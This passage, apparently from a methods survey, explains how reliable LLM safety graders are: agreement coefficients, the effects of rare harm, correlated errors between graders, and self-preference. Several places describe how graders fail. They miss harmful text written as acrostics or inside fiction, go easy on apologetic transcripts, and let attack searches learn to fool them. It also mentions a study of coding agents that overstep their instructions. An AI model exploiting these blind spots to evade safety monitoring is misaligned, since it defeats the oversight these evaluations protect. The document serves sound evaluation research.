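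By this test, the typo effect in Llama is not occasion noise. It appeared under greedy decoding and hardly changed across four random draws of errors in which Ryu and colleagues mixed typos with slang and missing punctuation. Each draw produced between 253 and 288 switches away from "neither" and no more than four towards it. The apology effect in GPT-4 Turbo is also far too large to be chance, since repeat runs changed win rates by only 0.5 points. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found lasting inconsistency. Its measure of how often two Qwen3 judges contradicted themselves about the same pair of answers barely changed as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. For the smaller judge, it stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 on the harder questions.

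Whether a lasting effect counts as bias or as pattern noise depends on whether its direction is the same across transcripts. If apologies consistently make a grader more lenient, its average error on apologetic transcripts shifts, which is a bias. If rewording makes it harsher on some transcripts and more lenient on others, the effects largely cancel on average and resemble pattern noise.

An ordinary audit can't detect wording effects directly, because it contains only one version of each response. If only one grader is lenient about apologies, the difference appears as pattern noise, but if all the graders are, the audit can't detect the error. Nine of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 graders leaned the same way, so a shared error is a real possibility.

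### Repeatable errors

A program that labels every transcript "harmless" has no occasion noise and gives the same verdict after any rewording. If only 5% of attacks succeed, it is right 95% of the time but misses every successful attack. Mistral 8x7B had a similar problem. It was the only grader in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study that never changed a verdict between runs, but it preferred the version with the apology by 40 points.

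Ryu and colleagues likewise point out that they measured stability, and that the judges' original verdicts may have been wrong. Typos could in principle have caused a judge to detect a stereotype it had missed in the clean text. The team considers this unlikely because the typos added no content and had the strongest effect on the least robust judges.

Setting the temperature to zero can make errors worse while making verdicts more repeatable. Suppose a grader that answers with a single token has a 55% chance of calling each of 100 borderline transcripts harmful at temperature 1. It will flag about 55 of them, and a different set each time. With greedy decoding, it will flag all 100 on every run, barring rounding differences. If half of the transcripts are harmful, the count is off by about 5 at temperature 1 and by 50 with greedy decoding.

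## Choosing and reading an agreement coefficient

Most studies report agreement between graders as a single number. Several coefficients are in common use, and the same verdicts can show excellent agreement on one and agreement no better than chance on another.

### From percentage agreement to the intraclass correlation

Percentage agreement is the share of transcripts on which two graders give the same verdict. With more graders, it is the average over all pairs. If three of four graders call a transcript harmful, three of the six pairs agree, so agreement on that transcript is 50%.

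Pairwise agreement can be much higher than unanimous agreement. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used three graders to test a patch meant to make fine-tuned models safer. Over 275,966 items, pairs of graders agreed on 36% to 54%, but all three agreed on only 22%. When only one grader scored the same responses, the patch sometimes seemed to make models less safe.

Cohen's kappa compares two graders' agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

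kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If grader A flags a share a of the transcripts and grader B flags a share b, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This is how often they would agree if each kept its own flagging rate but placed its flags at random. Kappa is negative when they agree less often than that.

Fleiss' kappa extends the formula to any number of graders. It averages observed agreement over pairs of graders and calculates chance agreement from the label shares pooled across all graders. It requires the same number of verdicts for every transcript.

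Fleiss' kappa pools the graders' flag rates to estimate chance agreement and Cohen's kappa doesn't, so they respond differently when one grader is stricter than the other. Suppose two graders agree on 60 of 100 transcripts, both flagging 30 as harmful and both passing 30. If each grader flags a different 20 of the other 40, both kappas are 0.20. If one grader flags all 40, the graders disagree just as often, but chance agreement under Cohen's kappa falls from 50% to 42% and the coefficient rises to 0.31, while Fleiss' kappa stays at 0.20.

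Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For severity scores, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference between two scores. Suppose three graders give one transcript 5, 5 and 6 and another 9, 8 and 9, while a third transcript gets only 1 and 2 because one call failed. The average squared difference between scores for the same transcript, weighted by the number of scores, is 0.75. The average across all pairs of the eight scores is 18.25, so alpha is 1 − 0.75/18.25 = 0.96. Alpha still uses the third transcript's two remaining scores, which makes it convenient for incomplete tables. For yes-or-no verdicts on many transcripts, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

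The intraclass correlation (ICC), familiar from the peer-review studies, comes in two versions. The "agreement" version counts level noise as error, and the "consistency" version leaves it out. With the variances from the earlier worked example, they are:

- agreement: 4.44 / (4.44 + 0.83 + 0.50 + 0.33) = 0.73
- consistency: 4.44 / (4.44 + 0.50 + 0.33) = 0.84

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise researchers to calculate both the agreement and consistency versions of the coefficient, and to treat a consistency value higher than the agreement value as a sign of systematic differences between raters. The agreement version suits scores that will be compared with a fixed release limit, while the consistency version suits scores used to rank transcripts. Researchers should report which version they used, because Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018)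 found in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* that even specialists don't agree on which to use for repeat measurements.

For a scale with a few steps, such as refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, weighted kappa gives more weight to a two-step disagreement than to a one-step disagreement.

| Verdicts | Suitable coefficient |
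|---|---|
| Yes or no, two graders | Cohen's kappa |
| Yes or no, several graders, none missing | Fleiss' kappa |
| Yes or no, or severity scores, some missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| A few ordered steps, two graders | Weighted kappa |
| Severity scores, none missing | Intraclass correlation |

### When harm is rare

Suppose two graders each flag 6% of transcripts, and both flag the same 2%:

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
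|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| A: harmless | 4% | 90% | 94% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

If two graders each flag 6% of transcripts and agree on 92% of them, chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If each grader instead flags half of the transcripts and they still agree on 92%, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84.

The 92% is the probability that the graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen transcript. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over random flagging they achieve. Graders that each flagged 6% of transcripts at random would agree on 88.7% of them, so 92% is only a modest improvement.

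High agreement with a low kappa is common in practice. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Their kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes". Changing the shared verdicts to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation model and the human annotator agreed on 92% of responses, but the kappa calculated from their counts is only 0.21.

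Percentage agreement is a fair substitute for kappa only when the labels are balanced. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) ran each combination of 12 models and three prompts five times on roughly balanced data, most of it about harmful output. Agreement across the five runs was at least 95.5% for every combination. Fleiss' kappa hardly differed from percentage agreement, so they concluded that chance correction was unnecessary. But 95.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.91 when the labels are evenly split, and only 0.53 when 5% of the verdicts are "harmful".

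### How kappa misleads

Kappa can fall when harmful transcripts become rarer, even if the graders are no worse. Suppose each of two graders catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are conditionally independent given the true label. If half of the transcripts are harmful, the graders agree on 86% of transcripts and kappa is 0.72. If 5% are harmful, they agree on 90%, but kappa is only 0.41. A team that compares kappas from two collections with different rates of harm may therefore mistake a difference in the transcripts for a change in the graders.

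If both graders use the same single label for every transcript, chance agreement is 100% and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses two models to classify research papers, omits kappa for a set whose papers all belong to one category by design.

Kappa also becomes unreliable when almost everything is harmful. In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) attacked a weak target model and had three graders decide whether each response was a failure. Pairs of graders agreed 80–87% of the time, with kappas from −0.05 to −0.11. These figures match the pilot's 30 prompts, although the final study had 45. On 30 prompts, they imply that the graders passed seven responses in total, each passed by only one grader.

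The choice of cases may explain this. Khandelwal's program keeps attacking until it confirms a failure, and the analysis apparently includes only the last response to each prompt, which leaves out responses that every grader passed. Khandelwal also recommends reporting disagreement by category. The graders disagreed on five responses in instruction-following, two in tool use and none in reasoning.

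Some researchers replace kappa with a coefficient that stays high when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and uses percentage agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 0.5 for yes-or-no labels. AC1 sets it at 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of items flagged, averaged across the graders. In the rare-harm example, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91.

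Neither coefficient is a corrected version of kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites the objection that switching to AC1 changes the underlying model. The change matters when harm is rare. If a program that labels everything "harmless" replaces grader B, agreement rises from 92% to 94% and AC1 rises from 0.91 to 0.94, but kappa falls to zero.

### Agreement on the harmful cases

A more direct approach is to calculate agreement separately for each label:

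agreement on "harmful" = 2 × transcripts both flag / (A's flags + B's flags)

In the rare-harm example, agreement on "harmful" is 4/12, or 33%, and agreement on "harmless" is 180/188, or 96%. If one grader flags a transcript, the other has a one-in-three chance of flagging it too. When each grader flags half of the transcripts, both figures are 92%. In the Wan study, agreement on "harmful" between the moderation model and the annotator was 25%.

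The separate figures matter because red-teamers act mainly on the harmful verdicts. They may read only the flagged transcripts and fix the weaknesses found there. High agreement on obvious refusals is little help with that work.

This figure is imprecise when the sample is small. In an audit of 200 transcripts, each grader would flag 12, including 4 that both flag, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of A's flagged transcripts that B also flags would run from about 10% to 65%. Oversampling borderline transcripts, with the weights described earlier, makes the estimate more precise.

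Averaging across types of harm can hide the same problem. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, Gemini-3-Flash had an average kappa of 0.30 with human annotators. Its kappa was 0.85 for reading forbidden files, but −0.01 for tampering with the system environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the negative values to the rarity of those violations. Rarity does depress kappa, but values this close to zero mean that the model and the humans hardly ever flagged the same cases, so there is no evidence that the model can detect these two types of violation.

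### Six graders on advice and violence

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) measured how agreement depends on the question and the type of harm.

The first group of requests sought advice or automated decisions in regulated fields, such as credit and hiring. It had 50 original requests and five variants of each with different names, places and currencies, making 300 with the originals. A second group of 56 requests concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered all the requests in both groups, and Google Translate put the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

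Six graders (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Command-A) then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The results for English were:

| Criterion | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
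| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The safety alpha of −0.04 means two safety verdicts on the same piece of advice differed slightly more often (26%) than two verdicts drawn at random from all the advice (25%). The graders agreed nearly as often about safety as about whether the response explained its decision, but alpha for explanations was 0.54 because they used both labels often there, while most of their safety verdicts were "safe".

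Haiku accounts for much of the disagreement about safety. It rated most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice. Averaged over the six languages, it agreed with the other graders only 45% of the time, while the reported averages imply that the other five agreed with one another about 93% of the time. Alpha counts this difference in severity as disagreement. But severity doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since none of the six graders had an average kappa above 0.10 with the others.

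Haiku, the outlier, may also have followed the instructions most closely. The grading prompt's examples of unsafe content include advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do damage. A majority vote would have overruled Haiku without settling whether the prompt was meant to be read literally.

In every language, alpha for safety was much lower for advice requests (−0.04 to −0.01) than for violence requests (0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French). The French and Farsi figures for advice are identical on all six criteria, so one set is probably a copying error.

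Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared each grader's verdicts across the six languages. Command-A gave the same safety verdict on advice 98.7% of the time and Haiku 80.0%, but Command-A's alpha was 0.09 and Haiku's was 0.58. Command-A called almost everything safe, and when it called something unsafe in one language, it rarely did so in the others. For violent content, four of the six graders had alphas of at least 0.75.

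In one case, GPT-4o-mini predicted a loan applicant's credit score in a single sentence. Gemini rated the English version safe but the Hindi version unsafe for lacking an explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi rating.

For the paraphrase test, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each piece of English advice in ten ways. The graders' alphas for safety ranged from 0.08 for Command-A to 0.65 for Haiku. Agreement about whether the response explained its decision was only 64–78%, but some of the disagreement may come from the rewrites. One rewrite cut the response to one or two sentences, which could remove the explanation, and others made the recommendation stronger or more cautious. The graders also ran at their default temperatures, without repeated runs on identical text, so some of the differences in grades across languages and paraphrases may be occasion noise.

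The study has no human reference labels beyond its small qualitative check, so it can't show which graders were right. All the responses came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the graders. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't expect another model to change their conclusions, but they didn't test this. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused the violent requests or answered with standard disclaimers, and both kinds of response are easy to grade. Agreement could be lower on transcripts from a successful attack, where a target gives partial or disguised instructions.

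### Consistent graders that are wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgements in total. The graders chose the better of two answers, and the benchmarks supplied the correct choices.

Two graders were almost perfectly repeatable but tended to favour an answer because of its position. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 across repeat runs on MT-Bench. But when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs, and on 37% in the harder JudgeBench. Its kappa with the correct JudgeBench labels was 0.289, the third lowest of the 21 graders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a smaller position bias. Two graders with the same position bias would also agree with each other on wrong verdicts.

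Models that did well on one benchmark did not always do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues also warn that percentage agreement makes graders look better than they are. On MT-Bench, every grader's percentage agreement with the human labels was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer or tie), chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The percentage leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them, so the two figures cover different sets of pairs.

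Norman and colleagues also found that the layout of a test can make kappa uninformative. The standard software for the third benchmark, RewardBench, puts the correct answer first in every pair. Because the correct label never varies, kappa was zero for every grader. When they randomised the order, the kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

### What "substantial" agreement means

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), by the statisticians Landis and Koch:

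| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | Above 0, up to 0.20 |

Landis and Koch presented a general statistical method and illustrated it with one example from clinical diagnosis. They did not derive the boundaries in their agreement scale from the consequences of mistakes. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, which uses the scale to test a questionnaire for child-care centres, notes that Landis and Koch themselves called the scale arbitrary.

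Researchers still use it for LLMs, as *Whose Safety?* does, but they sometimes change the labels. Khandelwal calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate". *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses a separate scale for the ICC, taken from Koo and Li, in which 0.70 is also "moderate" and "good" applies only to values above 0.75.

The customary threshold for Krippendorff's alpha is 0.80. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.867 among four LLM graders and cites this threshold as evidence of reliability. But the researchers drew 50 responses from each fifth of the scoring range. If responses normally cluster in one part of the range, sampling this way widens the spread of scores and raises alpha, just as a narrow selection of NIH applications lowered the ICC. The four graders also came from only two companies.

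What counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out. Suppose two graders each flag 20 of 1,000 transcripts, and 13 of those transcripts are flagged by both. Kappa is 0.64, or "substantial". Both graders report an attack success rate of 2%, so a team that needs only the rate may be satisfied. But the graders disagree on 14 of the 27 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, which is a serious problem for a team that has to decide which ones to investigate.

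Two graders can have "almost perfect" agreement and still lead to opposite release decisions. Suppose the release limit is an attack success rate of 5%. Grader A flags 45 of 1,000 transcripts, and grader B flags the same 45 and 10 more. Kappa is 0.89, but the model passes under grader A with a rate of 4.5% and fails under grader B with a rate of 5.5%.

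## Why LLM graders make the same mistakes

When every grader makes the same error, a noise audit counts the error as agreement. Suppose a team uses five copies of one model, at temperature zero, to grade 200 transcripts, 40 of which are harmful. The model overlooks harmful instructions inside fiction, so it misses 12 of the 40, and it makes no other mistakes. Apart from occasional rounding differences, all five copies flag the same 28 transcripts. The audit finds almost no level, pattern or occasion noise, and Krippendorff's alpha is close to 1. But the attack success rate comes out at 14% instead of 20%, and averaging the five copies' grades doesn't change it.

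Anand accessed the same judge through two providers and compared the two copies' scores. The variance of their disagreement about the systems they scored was only 1.4–5.0% of that between distinct current models. Adding a copy of a judge to a panel raises the panel's agreement but adds almost no information.

Different models share errors, as copies of one model do, and auditors can't tell how many from the verdicts alone.

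### Correlated verdicts and correlated errors

Accurate graders must agree on most transcripts, because each is usually right. The two graders in the earlier example, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, agreed on 82% of transcripts. If half of the transcripts are harmful, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.64, even though the correlation between their errors is zero.

Now suppose the two graders make half of their errors on the same transcripts, so both are wrong on 5%. Their agreement rises to 90%, and the correlation between their errors is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.44. Two better graders, each right on 94.7% of transcripts and with independent errors, would also agree on 90%, so a team can't tell from the verdicts alone which pair it has.

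Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. If two models both get a question with three wrong options wrong, they would choose the same option a third of the time by guessing randomly. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated link between them.

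Comparing models' agreement on errors with random guessing is a weak test, because a wrong option can tempt anyone, including people. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. In the collection of 71 models, pairs from the same company agreed on errors 2.2 percentage points more often. Pairs of models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. In the larger collection, sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.0. A team that picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get graders whose errors are more alike than those of weaker models.

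This measure doesn't work for yes-or-no verdicts, because two graders that are both wrong about a transcript must have given the same verdict. The relevant measure there is how often both graders are wrong about the same transcript.

### Shared training

Researchers have proposed several causes of shared errors, and the evidence for them varies:

| Possible cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
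| Overlapping training data | Inferred |
| Training on another model's outputs or labels | Favouritism measured; shared grading errors inferred |
| One rubric for all graders | Effect on agreement measured; effect on errors inferred |
| Reliance on the same surface cues | Shared misses measured in safety grading; reliance on cues inferred from them |
| Similar safety training | Refusals measured in one grader; shared reluctance inferred |
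| Kinship between grader and target | Measured, with mixed results |
| Attacks selected by a grader's score | Measured in coding; some evidence from red-teaming |

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't directly test how much overlap in that data contributes to shared errors. Training on much of the same text would produce correlated errors across companies, but so would questions that are hard for every model. Some evidence suggests that a common origin matters. Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how much of the scale each judge used. However, this figure compares the judges' scores with each other and doesn't measure which judges were right.

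Training on another model's outputs is easier to study, because researchers can do the training themselves. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers and had the three original models judge these "students" against one another.

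The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favor their own students. For each student, it takes the win rate under the student's own judge, subtracts the average win rate under both judges, and divides the result by that average. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%. The measured scores were 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

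More distant relationships had smaller effects. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced the training answers, the score was 8.9% with other models from the same series as judges and 2.8% with judges from older series. The score stayed at 19–22% when a student learned from a model that had learned from the judge.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students' responses, which they identified no better than chance. The responses did differ recognisably, since a small classifier could tell 82% of the time which of three students had written one. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting reduced the score to 9.8%.

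A score near zero could mean that neither GPT-4o nor Llama favoured any student, or that both favoured the same one. Two judges with the same bias would pass this test, as they would pass a noise audit, because they agree with each other.

The study used ordinary questions, and a judge may prefer an answer that it would grade as harmful. The study also didn't test graders trained on another model's labels. Such graders would probably learn that model's mistakes along with its correct verdicts, but this is an inference.

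### Shared rubrics and surface cues

Graders that use the same rubric share its gaps. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score answers to 100 writing tasks. When each grader wrote its own rubric, the correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving the graders the same five headings, such as style and structure, restored 62% of the agreement, even though each grader still wrote its own criteria under them.

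Some of this agreement is desirable, because a common rubric makes the graders apply the same criteria. It becomes a problem when the rubric is wrong. If a rubric for harmful content omits misinformation, every grader that follows it closely will pass fake news, and the audit will show high agreement. Song, Zheng and Xu measured agreement without correct scores for comparison, so their results can't show how often graders agree on a wrong score.

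They also argue that judges agree because they all reward formatting, fluency and a confident tone. In their main example, a model wrote an investor pitch for a company offering paid tutoring to schoolchildren in China. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned such businesses in 2021. When the judges first had to recall relevant facts about the field, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

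Across all the tasks, this extra step lowered the correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. Song, Zheng and Xu conclude that much of the original agreement was superficial. But in the new procedure each judge also wrote its own rubric, and that alone lowers agreement. So although the pitch is good evidence of a shared mistake, the drop in average correlation is weaker evidence that such mistakes are common.

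*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared seven graders' verdicts with reference labels for responses to Chinese safety questions. All seven missed most of the unsafe responses written as acrostics, in which the first letters of successive lines spell out a message. Other errors were specific to one grader. For example, PolyGuard flagged nearly all the safe responses to several role-playing prompts. An audit would detect PolyGuard's errors as disagreement but miss most of the errors on acrostics.

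The same study found that some graders rely on the apparent format of a task instead of the meaning of the response. Graders can also make the reverse mistake and flag text because it sounds dangerous. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that graders respond more to malicious wording than to whether the instructions would work. Nine of 11 graders shared another reaction to wording, the leniency towards apologies described earlier.

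### Reluctance to grade harmful text

Most general chat models have had safety training that discourages them from engaging with harmful material. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) argues that this training conflicts with a grader's task. A grader that reads instructions for making malware may refuse to score them or score them too low. If several companies train their models in similar ways, their graders could make these mistakes on the same transcripts.

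*ADVERSA* does not measure how often this happens. In its 15 conversations, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both the targets and the judges. Each judge scored every reply from 1, for a flat refusal, to 5, for complete and usable help. Four attacks succeeded, and all three judges gave each of them at least 4, so they do give high scores to some harmful text. Most of their disagreements were about whether a refusal deserved 1 or 2.

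Owiredu-Ashley used three judges so that any conflict with their safety training would show up as disagreement. That works if one judge is more reluctant than the others. But if all three wrongly give a harmful reply a 2, they agree, and the study has no human labels to expose the error. Each model also judged its own replies, but Owiredu-Ashley says the sample is too small to show whether this affected the scores.

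*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese model, reports that its judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety questions for every model tested, whatever the answer contained. The safety averages in all eight earlier result files were therefore based on four questions, and nobody had noticed. Because the study had only one judge, it doesn't show whether models from other companies would refuse the same questions. If they did, an audit that uses only complete rows would drop both questions.

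### Graders related to the target

A grader may also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade other models' answers. These graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They underrated more accurate models because they marked a right answer as wrong whenever they would have answered differently.

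Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that approves its own wrong answer may be favouring itself or may be unable to work out the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for the judges' ability and found that measured self-preference on a set of maths problems fell by 99% on average. On a multiple-choice exam, it remained statistically significant for seven of 11 models. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that recognition plays a part. When a judge's own answer was wrong, recognising that answer as its own had a correlation of 0.63 with preferring it.

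Another approach is to hold the answer fixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared the rank that a model's own judge gave an answer with the average rank that other models' judges gave the same answer. This avoids mistaking strong answers for self-preference, because the outside judges rank those answers highly too. But if the outside judges have similar preferences to the model's own judge, the comparison would understate its bias.

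Two studies tested whether judges favour their own model family in safety grading. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, analysed 7,489 verdicts and adjusted for each judge's severity and each target's failure rate. Judges were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found no such pattern when GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged AI counsellors. The two judges agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's turns and 62% of Gemini 2.5's, the highest rates among the eight counsellors. If each judge had been lenient only towards its own family, agreement on those two counsellors should have been lower than on the rest. This evidence is weak because some counsellors' responses may have been harder to judge than others.

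A red-teaming panel needs some graders that don't share the others' weakness. It makes little difference whether a grader is lenient because it is biased toward the target model or because it can't recognise a bad response. If one of four graders is related to the target, its leniency shows up as a difference from the other three. An audit may miss the leniency if all four are related to the target, because they may all share it.

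### Attacks selected by a grader

Automated red-teaming often uses a grader to decide which attacks to keep, which concentrates the grader's errors in the results. Suppose a program tries 1,000 attacks, of which 20 produce harmful output. The grader correctly flags 18 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. The program keeps all 67 flagged attacks, but only 27% of them worked. If it then develops new attacks from these 67, it may get better at fooling the grader.

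A second grader with the same error rates but independent errors would reject about 47 of the 49 false successes. If it instead made the same errors as the first grader, it would confirm all 67 successes on the list, and the two graders would agree perfectly even though nearly three-quarters of those successes were false.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) demonstrates the process in programming. A search for solutions that a judge would score highly found one with a bug in how it handled time intervals that touch, and the more expensive of two judges praised it. That judge solved the task itself in only one of three attempts, and its wrong answers contained variants of the same mistake. The cheaper judge solved the task all three times and judged the buggy solution correctly. In red-teaming, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that some attack success rates fall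 after correction for graders' false alarms, which fits this explanation.

### The effective number of graders

The gain from averaging several graders depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Let σ² be the variance of one grader's error, k the number of graders, and r the average correlation between two graders' errors. The variance of the sum of k errors consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides the variance by k²:

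variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

When the errors of k graders are independent, their correlation r is zero, and averaging the scores reduces the error variance from σ² to σ²/k. Averaging the scores of five copies of one model leaves the variance at σ², because r is 1.

The effective number of graders is the number of independent graders whose average would have the same variance:

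effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine graders. The effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so no number of graders with this correlation could be worth more than 2.56 independent ones. The table compares this with a correlation of 0.2:

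| Graders | Effective number, r = 0.2 | Effective number, r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 2.56 |

The formula assumes that all graders have equally variable errors and that r is about the same for every pair. Kohli checked the result with a method that doesn't require equal correlations and got 2.16. The formula also covers only the part of the error that varies from transcript to transcript, so it leaves out any average bias the graders share.

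### Nine graders and 100 human labels

Kohli's nine graders came from seven model families, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Their main task was language inference rather than safety. They read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In a variant called AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for a short story. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The study used 1,000 items from each of three collections, split equally among items with high, moderate and low human agreement.

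In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added. To measure how far the panel fell short of this ideal, Kohli simulated a panel of voters. Each simulated voter made the same kinds of errors as one of the real graders, at the same rates for each correct label and level of difficulty, but the voters' errors were otherwise independent. Kohli also ran a fourth test on the paired answers in RewardBench.

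| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of graders | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of the nine graders | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Simulated independent voters | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On the three inference collections, the panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voters would have been. On MNLI, all nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. For independent voters, the rate would be about 0.02%.

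Difficulty explains only part of the correlation between graders' errors. When Kohli shuffled each grader's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so an item that people find easy but most models find hard counts as evidence of dependence, whatever the reason.

Choosing graders from different companies did little to prevent shared mistakes. The average correlation on MNLI was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best grader from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models tend to make the same errors.

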